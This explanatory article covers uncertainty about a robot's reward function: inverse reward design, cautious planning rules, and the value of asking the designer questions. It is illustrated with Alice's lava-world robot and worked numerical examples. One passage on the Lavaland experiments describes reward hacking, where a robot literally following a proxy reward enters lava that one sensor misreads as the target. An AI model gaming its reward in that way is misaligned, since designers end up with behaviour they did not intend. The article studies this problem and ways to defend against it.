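# Asking the Designer or Playing Safe: Two Responses to Uncertainty About a Robot's Reward Function

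## What a written reward function leaves uncertain

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a robot does. A robot that plans, or that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), looks for the behaviour with the largest total. The designer, who writes the rule, therefore tries to make that behaviour the one she wants. This is called reward design. Usually, the robot then optimises whatever the designer wrote. Since 2017, a line of research in robotics and AI safety has instead assumed that the written reward is only evidence about what the designer wants, so the robot should stay uncertain about its own goal. Such a robot can plan for outcomes that are acceptable under many of the rewards the designer may have had in mind, and it can also ask her what she wants.

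The premise has some empirical support. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. The same team then asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a small grid world in which an agent should stay fed for as long as possible and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Even there, 53% wrote one whose optimal behaviour differed significantly from what they intended, partly because they tended to score each move as good or bad in itself, whereas the learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a similar practice in that field. Researchers described how they had designed the rewards for eight publications, and in every case they had set up a reward and then adjusted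 it by hand until the learned behaviour satisfied them.

Language models now do some of this adjusting, but the difficulty remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model proposes a reward, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the reward based on the result. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's built-in reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The only two raters were also authors, so their ratings are weak evidence. But a policy scripted for the paper to hop along facing backwards earned a comparable reward, which is hard to attribute to the raters' judgment.

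### Alice, her robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to drive to a target location. She expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. This reward produces the right behaviour in every setting she considered. Later the robot arrives somewhere with lava. Alice never thought about lava and her reward contains no penalty for it, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through.

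The lava example is deliberately dramatic, as its inventors admit. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a more ordinary one, in which Alice has a program that shops for flights. She tells it only to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for stops, the program switches to the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She also dislikes overnight flights, but she wasn't reminded to say so because the program had never wrongly picked one. On its next search, it buys a cheap overnight flight.

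A Markov decision process is a standard model of a task, made up of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state given the current state and action, a reward function and, in this version, a fixed number of steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call everything except the reward function a world model. It describes where the robot can go and what its actions do, but not what is worth doing. The training environment is the world model Alice had in mind when she wrote the reward, with grass, dirt and targets. The test environment is a new world model, with lava, in which the robot has to act.

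A trajectory $\xi$ is the path that the robot takes through its states. Features, written $\phi(\xi)$, are numbers that summarise the trajectory, for instance how many steps it spends on each kind of terrain. The reward is linear in these features:

$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

This multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Choosing a reward function then means choosing the weights $w$, here one each for target, dirt, grass and lava.

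Alice writes down a proxy reward with weights $\tilde{w}$. The true reward, with weights $w^*$, expresses what she wants, but nobody has written it down. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe the designer as someone who knows the task but knows the true reward only implicitly, so she has to turn an intuition into numbers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same two terms and treats the true reward as too complex for anyone to codify exactly. On that view, a gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is normal and would remain even if designers were more careful.

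### From one proxy to a distribution over true rewards

To work out how much Alice's proxy reveals about what she wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the more it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. They compare this with the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, if Alice had wanted the robot to cross lawns, she would have written a different reward. The robot can't make the same inference about lava, because the training environment had none and so Alice had no reason to mention it.

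As a formula, the probability that a designer with true weights $w^*$ writes the proxy $\tilde{w}$ for the training environment $\tilde{M}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta \; \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\,]\big)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the trajectories the robot would follow in training if it optimised the proxy. The expression in square brackets is the true reward of those trajectories, and the formula averages it. The proxy's weights affect this average only through the behaviour they produce.

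The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. When $\beta$ is zero, she picks at random, so her choice carries no information. As $\beta$ grows, she more often picks the proxies that produce the best behaviour, and in the limit she picks only those. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same exponential form for a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best one; a wider margin gives a smaller $\beta$. Because $\beta$ multiplies the reward, its size is meaningful only relative to the units of reward.

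According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a single fixed $\beta$ also treats every departure from the best choice as uniform random noise, with no systematic bias. This assumption is a poor fit for a designer who consistently overrates speed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference about human values needs richer models of imperfect choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the simple error model among the limitations of their method.

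Bayes' rule turns the formula around. The robot begins with a prior $P(w)$, its distribution over possible true rewards before it sees the proxy, and multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the proxy that Alice wrote:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

where $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature vector of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The result is the reward posterior. The normalising constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$ is hard to compute because it integrates over every proxy that Alice could have written, and each of those requires the solution of a separate planning problem. One of the approximations in the 2017 paper gives $\beta$ a concrete reading: the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, and then reasons as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times.

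### Why the weight on lava stays unknown

A small example shows what the posterior can and cannot determine. Suppose the training environment has two routes to the target, one over five cells of dirt and one over three cells of grass. Both routes reach the target, so its weight cancels out. Alice could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and she wrote the first. The robot considers four candidate true rewards and gives each a prior probability of a quarter. With $\beta = 1$, the numbers are as follows.

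| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Reward of dirt route | Reward of grass route | Chance that Alice writes the dirt proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 0 | −5 | −9 | 0.98 | 32% |
| −1, −3, −10 | −5 | −9 | 0.98 | 32% |
| −1, −3, +1 | −5 | −9 | 0.98 | 32% |
| −1, −1, 0 | −5 | −3 | 0.12 | 4% |

The proxy is strong evidence against the candidate that treats grass like dirt, because a designer with that true reward would probably have sent the robot over the grass. The other three candidates differ only in the weight on lava. No route in training touches lava, so that weight multiplies zero throughout the calculation, including in the normalising constant, and the three likelihoods are identical. Even a better designer would not help distinguish them. As $\beta$ rises without limit, the probability of the grass-tolerant candidate falls to zero and the probability of each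 of the other three approaches one third.

They are equal because the prior was even. A robot that started out believing unfamiliar terrain is usually dangerous would still believe it just as strongly.

The weight on grass remains uncertain too. A weight of −30 would also send the robot over the dirt, and its likelihood is almost 1, compared with 0.98 for −3, so the proxy barely distinguishes the two. Alice's choice is evidence that the grass route is worse, but gives little information about how much worse. Rewards that produce the same training behaviour therefore stay about equally likely, and the differences between them could matter in a test environment where the only way around a lawn is very long.

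More evidence of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for several common sources of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, many reward functions fit equally well even when the data are infinite. They add that this is harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same outcome in the intended use. That condition holds for the lava weight in Alice's training environment, because the robot takes the dirt path whatever that weight is.

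A reward function that works in training can fail once the environment changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a lemma about data that determine, at most, the expected reward of each action under the training dynamics. For any true reward function, there is another that matches it perfectly in training but takes arbitrary values at the states and actions where the new environment behaves differently. For example, Alice could check her robot on a thousand maps of grass and dirt and learn nothing about how it should treat lava.

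### What the uncertainty costs, and two responses to it

The usual measure of the damage is regret: the true reward of the best available plan minus the true reward of the plan the robot follows. Suppose the test environment offers a detour over eight cells of dirt, which earns −8, and a shortcut over two cells of lava. If the true weight on lava is −10, the shortcut earns −20 and has a regret of 12. If the weight is 0, the shortcut earns 0 and the detour has a regret of 8. If the weight is +1, the shortcut earns +2 and the detour has a regret of 10. The robot cannot compute its regret because it does not know the true reward, but experimenters can when they fix the true reward themselves. Ratner and colleagues, for example, measured regret on 100 randomly generated environments that their participants had not seen.

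The simplest way to use the posterior is to maximise expected reward. For linear rewards, this means planning with the posterior mean, the average of the candidate weights, with each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. In the example, the mean weight on lava is about −2.9. Two cells of lava therefore lower the expected reward by 5.8, while the detour lowers it by 8, so the robot drives into the lava despite a nearly one in three chance that the outcome is −20. The shortcut is better on average, but the mean would be the same if the robot were certain that each cell of lava lowered the reward by 2.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject this way of planning because it discards the uncertainty captured by the posterior.

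One way to account for the uncertainty is to hedge. The robot chooses behaviour that does acceptably under many of the rewards in the posterior, and leaves the posterior unchanged. In the example, it takes the detour and gives up 8 or 10 in reward whenever lava turns out to be harmless or good.

The alternative is a query, a question to the designer whose answer changes the posterior. If Alice says that lava is dangerous, the detour is the right plan. If she says that it is harmless, the robot can take the shortcut and avoid the detour's cost of 8. But someone has to think of asking about lava, and Alice has to be there and willing to take the time to answer.

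The 2017 paper combines its posterior with risk-averse planning, which avoids plans that could go badly under some plausible reward. The paper acknowledges a drawback: a robot that avoids whatever it has not seen will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. It expects follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) goes further and argues that a robot should actively help the designer find a better reward, as well as passively updating its estimate. It keeps the 2017 likelihood, as Mindermann and colleagues did earlier, but changes what the robot shows the designer.

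## Hedging: acting well under many possible rewards

To hedge, a robot needs a rule that turns the reward posterior into one plan. Maximising expected reward won't do, because for linear rewards it amounts to planning with the posterior mean, as the robot did when it drove into the lava:

$$\mathbb{E}[w^\top \phi(\xi)] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same plan, however much they differ in spread.

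### A detour or a crossing

Suppose a robot can take a detour worth 6 or cross terrain that its designer never considered. Crossing is worth 10 if the terrain is harmless and −20 if it is harmful. The posterior probability of harm is 0.05.

| Plan | Reward if harmless | Reward if harmful | Expected reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cross | 10 | −20 | 8.5 | −20 | 26 |

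A robot that plans with the mean reward crosses, because crossing has an expected reward of 8.5 and the detour has 6. It would keep crossing until the probability of harm passed 4 in 30, or about 13%. A robot that takes the detour gives up 2.5 in expected reward to avoid the risk of harm.

Whether hedging is worth that loss in expected reward depends on where the 0.05 came from. If it were a well-founded estimate, and if the reward already reflected how much the designer dislikes a disaster, crossing would be the standard choice. But a proxy written for an environment without this terrain provides no evidence about the terrain's weight, as the lava example showed. The 0.05 then comes only from the prior, and a prior of 0.15 would have reversed the decision, so much of the case for hedging rests on distrust of that number.

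### Four cautious rules

Worst-case planning (maximin) looks only at the lowest reward a plan could earn. In the appendix to the inverse reward design paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two versions, both of which start from a set $W$ of weights sampled from the posterior. The trajectory-wide version chooses

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \; \min_{w \in W} \; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

so a single candidate reward has to apply to the entire path. The other version takes the minimum separately at each time step $t$, where the robot is in state $s_t$:

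$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \; \sum_t \; \min_{w \in W} \; w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Under both rules, the robot takes the detour in the example if $W$ includes a weight vector under which the terrain is harmful. The rules can disagree when a path crosses several kinds of unfamiliar terrain. Suppose one of two candidate rewards gives mud −6 and gravel 0, and the other gives mud 0 and gravel −6. A path over one cell of each scores −6 under both candidates, so under the trajectory-wide rule the robot prefers it to a detour worth −8. The per-step rule uses the worst value for each cell separately, which gives the path −12, so the robot takes the detour even though neither candidate penalizes both mud and gravel.

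The per-step rule is easier to compute because it gives each state one fixed, pessimistic reward that an ordinary planner can use. It also performed substantially better in the appendix's comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this has to do with sampling. The trajectory-wide rule needs a single sampled weight vector that gives low reward to every kind of unfamiliar terrain, and a small sample may not contain one. The per-step rule can use a different vector for each kind.

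Sampling also makes the worst-case rule depend on probability, which it is supposed to ignore. If harm has a probability of 0.05, ten independent samples will all miss it about 60% of the time, and a worst-case planner that relies on them will then cross. With 100 samples, the chance of missing it is 0.6%.

A third rule subtracts a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation from the mean:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \; \mathbb{E}[w^\top \phi(\xi)] - k\,\mathrm{SD}[w^\top \phi(\xi)]$$

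In the example, crossing has a standard deviation of about 6.5, so with $k = 1$ it scores 2.0 and the robot takes the detour. Any $k$ above 0.38 gives the same choice. This rule does use the probabilities, and $k$ can be adjusted to suit the stakes.

However, penalizing the standard deviation also penalizes the chance of an unusually high reward. Suppose some terrain is worth 1 with probability 0.95 and 31 with probability 0.05, and the only alternative is to stand still and earn 0. Crossing is better under every candidate reward, but with $k = 1$ crossing scores about −4, so the robot stands still.

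Liampas (2023) points out in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* that if the penalty on spread is high enough, the robot may choose a harmful action because it is certain of the result. If the detour example had no detour, a robot with $k = 3$ would prefer a certain reward of −10 to a crossing that is probably worth +10.

Liampas subtracts the variance instead of the standard deviation. This makes the coefficient hard to interpret, because variance is in squared units of reward. With a coefficient of 1, crossing scores −34 and the robot takes the detour. Dividing every reward by 100 doesn't change what the designer wants, but crossing then scores 0.081 against 0.06 for the detour, so the robot crosses.

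Minimax regret compares each plan with what the robot could have achieved. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, take the idea from the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They first work out a plan's regret under each candidate reward, as if that candidate were the true one. The plan's maximum regret is the largest of these values. The robot then chooses the plan whose maximum regret is smallest:

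$$\xi^* = \arg\min_\xi \; \max_{w \in W} \; \Big( \max_{\xi'} w^\top \phi(\xi') - w^\top \phi(\xi) \Big)$$

The detour has a regret of 4 if the terrain is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. Crossing has a regret of 0 if the terrain is harmless and 26 if it is harmful. The robot takes the detour, which guarantees that no other plan would have earned more than 4 extra, whichever candidate is true.

Minimax regret and worst-case planning agree here because the harm is so large. Suppose instead that the bad case is rough ground, and crossing it is worth 5. A worst-case planner still takes the detour, which is worth 6, and gives up a likely 10 to avoid losing 1. A minimax-regret planner crosses, because its largest regret is then 1, compared with 4 for the detour. It switches to the detour only when the bad crossing is worth less than 2. The principle, as Regan and Boutilier describe it, is that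 a plan incurs a penalty under some reward only if another plan would have done better under that reward.

If the robot may also randomise, it can reduce its largest expected regret to about 3.5 by crossing with probability 2/15. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) note in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that minimax regret generally requires randomised policies. A designer may reasonably not want a robot that sometimes drives into possible lava to balance its regret across the possible rewards.

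Minimax regret also takes a lot of computation. Regan and Boutilier begin with a short list of candidate rewards and find the plan with the smallest maximum regret over that list. In the slowest step, they search all the candidates for the one under which this plan has the most regret. They add that candidate to the list and solve again, until the search finds no candidate that raises the plan's maximum regret.

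Taking the worst case separately at every step is quicker, but it causes the same problem as with mud and gravel. Rigter and colleagues, who allow for uncertain dynamics as well as uncertain costs, show that this shortcut is exact when the uncertainties in different states are independent. Otherwise it overstates the regret and can make the plan too cautious. They compromise by holding the candidate fixed for blocks of several steps. In tests on disaster rescue, medical treatment and underwater navigation, longer blocks improved the plans but required more computation.

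### Between the mean and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object to planning for the worst case as a general policy. They argue that a robot that avoids every new patch of red flooring because it might be lava is too conservative for most jobs. In their view, a car that sees an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern faces little risk.

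Their method maximises a weighted average of the mean and the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward over the worst few per cent of the posterior:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[w^\top \phi(\xi)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[w^\top \phi(\xi)]$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the second term covers the worst 5% of cases. In the detour example, these are exactly the cases where the terrain is harmful, so the term equals −20 for crossing. The robot therefore crosses only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.91. Unlike the standard deviation, this measure does not penalize a plan for possibly turning out unusually well.

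Brown and colleagues tried the method on a factory that has to decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Letting a machine keep running usually costs little but occasionally costs a lot. A policy that maximised expected reward never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of younger ones. Policies between these extremes gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the worst 1% of cases.

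Someone still has to choose $\lambda$, as with $k$. If the designer found it hard to assign a reward to grass, she may find it no easier to quantify her tolerance for risk.

### Rewards need a reference point

A worst-case choice can also depend on where the feature scale has its zero, which should not matter. Adding a constant vector $c$ to the features of every trajectory adds $w^\top c$ to each trajectory's reward. Under any one set of weights, this amount is the same for every trajectory, so their order stays the same. Their average rewards over the posterior also rise equally, so the mean planner's choice stays the same. But $w^\top c$ differs between candidate weights, and worst-case planning compares rewards across candidates, so its choice can change.

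The detour example shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose both plans have a fixed reward of 6 and one added feature, which equals 1 for crossing and 0 for the detour. The feature's weight is +4 if the terrain is harmless and −26 if it is harmful, which reproduces the original payoffs. Subtracting 1 from the feature makes it 0 for crossing and −1 for the detour.

| Plan | Original: harmless | Original: harmful | Original: lowest | Shifted: harmless | Shifted: harmful | Shifted: lowest |
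|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| Cross | 10 | −20 | −20 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The worst-case planner now crosses, although the terrain and the designer's wishes have not changed. Subtracting a standard deviation fails in the same way, because the detour is now the plan that looks uncertain. The mean planner still prefers crossing by 2.5, and the regrets are still 4 and 26, because regret compares plans only under the same weights. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call the property that the first two rules lack bonus invariance. Under this property, adding a bonus or penalty that a person receives in one state of the world whatever they do should not change what they choose.

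Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a reward is meaningful only relative to a reference point. Before taking the worst case, they use each candidate reward's weights to compute the value of a reference point, then subtract that value from the candidate reward. They tried three reference points.

One baseline was the initial state. If the starting position's value is fixed at zero, a robot that knows very little about the rewards around it tends to stay where it is. Another was the average feature counts $\tilde{\phi}$ of the proxy's behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done there. The last was the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible trajectories. This acts as a smoothed maximum, so subtracting it compares a trajectory with the best alternatives under the same weights, much as minimax regret does.

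The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a path like the ones it took in training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. In a test environment with no dirt paths, training behaviour would offer much less guidance.

Brown and colleagues use a grid world with red and white cells of unknown cost to show how much the reference can matter. The robot sees one demonstration, which stays on white cells, and then has to reach the exit from a corner the demonstration never visited. With $\lambda = 0$ and absolute reward as the measure, the robot takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may be costly too and the long way round crosses more of them. With the same posterior and level of caution, but reward measured relative to the demonstrator,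 the robot avoids red cells altogether, because a red cell could leave it worse off than a demonstrator who never entered one.

A demonstrator is a convenient reference because the robot need not be cautious everywhere. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which extends the method, a robot can imitate the demonstrator where the rewards are uncertain and still outperform it where the posterior gives high confidence that a state is good or bad.

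### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested hedging in Lavaland, a family of grid worlds built around Alice's robot. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that took the proxy reward literally with one that used the proxy to infer a posterior over the true reward and planned for the worst case. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

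In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. The proxy doesn't determine the weight on lava, so some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily. The robot that hedged therefore went around the lava, while the robot that took the proxy literally could drive straight through it.

A second version tested reward hacking, in which a robot earns a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. At test time, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally would enter the lava if the proxy relied on the second sensor. But there was no way to tell from training which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so rewards based on either one remained plausible. The worst-case plan was to head for a target on which both sensors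 agreed.

The hardest versions removed the terrain labels. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type, and no feature represented lava. In one condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target and fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers. In the other, they trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and attached rewards to its output.

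The hedging robot entered lava less often than the literal one. With raw observations, the pattern was essentially the same as in the versions with labels. Both robots did considerably worse with the classifier, which had to assign every lava cell to one of the three terrains it knew. On most maps, it had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without stating the figures, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gap.

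These results show that a robot can avoid a danger that its designer forgot and that it has no concept of. They are weaker evidence for hedging itself. The experiments compare the robot with one that follows the proxy literally, but not with one that plans with the mean of the same posterior, so they don't separate the benefit of the posterior from the benefit of caution. The measure also counts only lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also chosen their planning rule and reference point by comparing options on the first two versions, which probably makes the results on those versions look better than they should.

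### What caution costs

A later example includes the missing comparison. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer a posterior over rewards from demonstrations rather than from a proxy reward. In one small grid world, the robot knows the reward of every tile but one, which lies on the shortest way to the goal. After a single demonstration, it is still uncertain whether that tile is safe to cross. When the robot plans with the posterior mean, it values crossing at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it crosses. When Bajgar and colleagues subtract two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the robot goes around. If the drop is proportional to the number of standard deviations subtracted, the decision changes at slightly more than one.

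We can't tell from the example which choice was right, because that depends on the tile. To estimate how much return playing safe loses on average, Bajgar and colleagues used 100 random grid worlds to compare policies that maximise the mean return with policies that maximise the average return in the worst 10% of cases. They tested both an accurate posterior, which takes heavy computation, and their own faster approximation. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100.

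| Posterior used for planning | Policy maximises | Expected return over the accurate posterior | Average of the worst 10% | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Mean | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| Accurate | Worst 10% | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| Approximate | Mean | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| Approximate | Worst 10% | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |

With the accurate posterior, caution reduced expected return by 4.4 points and improved the worst cases by 2.2. With the approximation, it reduced expected return by 16.8 points and improved the worst cases by only 0.7. Both improvements are smaller than the standard errors of the figures. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that their approximation captures the tail of the posterior less well than its mean. This is a problem for hedging in general, because cautious rules depend on the tail, which is often the hardest part of a posterior to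 get right.

In the same experiment, a robot that judged policies by their worst cases would have rejected the policy that was best for the true reward. That policy averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases, far below any policy in the table, because it went through states that the demonstrations had not covered, and the posterior gave some probability to those states being bad.

Liampas reports a more extreme form of this, which he calls blindness to success. In his grid worlds, robots that planned for the worst of 100 samples, or with a heavy penalty on variance, tended to stay close to the start instead of heading for the goal. A light penalty on variance worked best of the four settings he tried. Even then, while the robot was still unsure what the designer wanted, it took very safe routes and earned much less than the best possible reward. That loss disappeared at about the point where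 the robot had nearly learned the reward, and by then a robot that planned with the mean was also optimal. The evidence comes from one preprint with simulated answers, but one would expect this pattern, since a cautious planner has little to avoid once the posterior is narrow.

In return, hedging protects the robot when nobody is there to ask. In Lavaland, Alice answered no questions after writing her proxy, and a car that finds an unknown object in its lane can't wait for a reply. The downside of a detour is also predictable, whereas the harm it avoids may be permanent.

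But the robot loses that much expected reward at every encounter. Taking the detour gives it no information about the terrain's true weight, so its posterior and its decision are the same the next time. In the example, it loses 250 in expected reward over 100 encounters, while a single answer from the designer could determine the right choice for all of them.

The terrain has one true weight, which is the same at every crossing, so the robot's gains and losses don't average out as they would over independent gambles. Over 100 crossings, the robot has a 95% chance of earning 1,000 and a 5% chance of losing 2,000, while 100 detours would earn it a certain 600. Repetition makes both the reward the robot gives up by being cautious and the loss it avoids 100 times larger.

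## What an answer is worth

A robot deciding whether to ask the designer or take the detour has to estimate the value of her answer before hearing it.

Suppose the robot can ask whether the unfamiliar terrain is harmful, and the designer always answers correctly. With probability 0.95 she says it is harmless, so the robot crosses and earns 10. With probability 0.05 she says it is harmful, so the robot takes the detour and earns 6. Its expected reward is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8. Without the answer, a robot that plans with the mean reward crosses and has an expected reward of 8.5, so the answer is worth 9.8 − 8.5 = 1.3.

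All of this gain comes from the one case in twenty in which the answer changes the plan. If the terrain is harmless, the robot would have crossed anyway. If it is harmful, the answer raises the result from −20 to 6, and 5% of that 26-point difference is 1.3.

This expected improvement in reward is the value of information. For a query $q$ with possible answers $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, \max_\xi \mathbb{E}[w^\top \phi(\xi) \mid y] \;-\; \max_\xi \mathbb{E}[w^\top \phi(\xi)]$$

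To compute the sum, the robot considers each possible answer, updates its posterior as if it had heard it, and finds the best plan. It then averages the expected rewards of these plans, weighted by the probability of each answer. The last term is the highest expected reward the robot can get by acting now. If a query carries a penalty, the robot should ask only when the value of information exceeds that penalty.

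### Answers that change no decision

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether or not the robot can use the answer. It is the expected fall in the entropy of the reward posterior. With two candidate reward functions, the entropy is zero if the robot is certain which is true and one bit if they are equally likely.

The robot's uncertainty about harm is 0.29 bits, and a perfect answer removes all of it. Suppose the robot also doesn't know whether the designer prefers gravel to sand or sand to gravel, and considers the two equally likely. A perfect answer to that question removes one bit, more than three times as much. But neither the detour nor the crossing touches gravel or sand, so the robot will do the same thing whatever she says about them. The answer has no value, yet a robot that chooses questions by information gain will ask about gravel first.

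Information gain is still popular, partly because it is easier to compute. The robot needs only its posterior, whereas computing the value of information requires a new plan for every possible answer. Information gain can also be a sensible substitute when nobody knows where the robot will work next, since gravel may matter there even if it doesn't matter now.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that information gain is a special case of the value of information. Suppose a robot's only job is to report its beliefs, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth. Its expected reward is then the negative of the entropy of its beliefs, so the improvement it expects from an answer equals the information gain.

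### Good's argument for free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that free information is always worth having before a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the result as showing that a coherent agent in Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell finds a forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson. Ramsey had also proved before Good that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, in a note published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

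The proof is short. Suppose the robot would cross if it did not ask. After any answer, it can still cross, so the best plan given that answer is at least as good as crossing. This holds for every answer, so it also holds on average. And the expected reward of crossing, averaged over the possible answers, is simply what the robot expects from crossing now. Therefore

$$\sum_y P(y)\, \max_\xi \mathbb{E}[w^\top\phi(\xi) \mid y] \;\ge\; \max_\xi \sum_y P(y)\, \mathbb{E}[w^\top\phi(\xi) \mid y] \;=\; \max_\xi \mathbb{E}[w^\top\phi(\xi)]$$

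Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and may set taxes separately in each state. If it chooses the best tax regime for each state, total income can't be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country. An answer is worth nothing when the same plan is best whatever the answer is, as with the question about gravel.

The conclusion depends on five premises, even though it sounds like a platitude. Each of the main difficulties with asking a designer arises when one of these premises is false. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the conclusion outright.

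Good assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule on exactly what it has learned, and knows in advance that it will. Ahmed and Salow describe a case that challenges this assumption. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and an observer can judge the position only to within one step. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd or one that pays $1 if it is even, or she can buy neither. Before looking, she should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells her only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. She loses in the same way wherever the hand is, so a free look costs her 60 cents for certain.

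The observer goes wrong because she can't tell exactly what the glance has taught her. If she knew that the glance had left only 52, 53 and 54 open, she could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow concede that this account of perception is open to dispute. A robot that asks in words is better placed because it has a record of the answer and can update on the fact that the designer gave that answer. But it could make the same mistake if it updated on a loose interpretation of the designer's words.

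The next premise is that the robot's model is correct. The inequality doesn't strictly need this, because it holds under the robot's own probabilities, however bad they are. A robot with a wrong model of the designer still expects to gain from her answers, but whether it actually gains depends on whether those probabilities are accurate. The premise fails under misspecification, when the hypotheses omit the true reward or the robot misunderstands how the designer answers.

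Good's proof also assumes that the information is free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that this means getting it takes no time or money and involves no missed opportunities. This assumption fails when there are query costs or the designer gets tired. It can also fail when the robot has to wait for an answer, because the proof assumes that every plan available before the question is still available afterwards, and a car that waits for a reply may no longer have room to brake.

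Asking must also leave the reward itself unchanged, even if the answer changes the robot's beliefs about it. This condition can fail with people. For example, a traveller who has never thought about overnight flights may begin to dislike them once her booking program asks about them.

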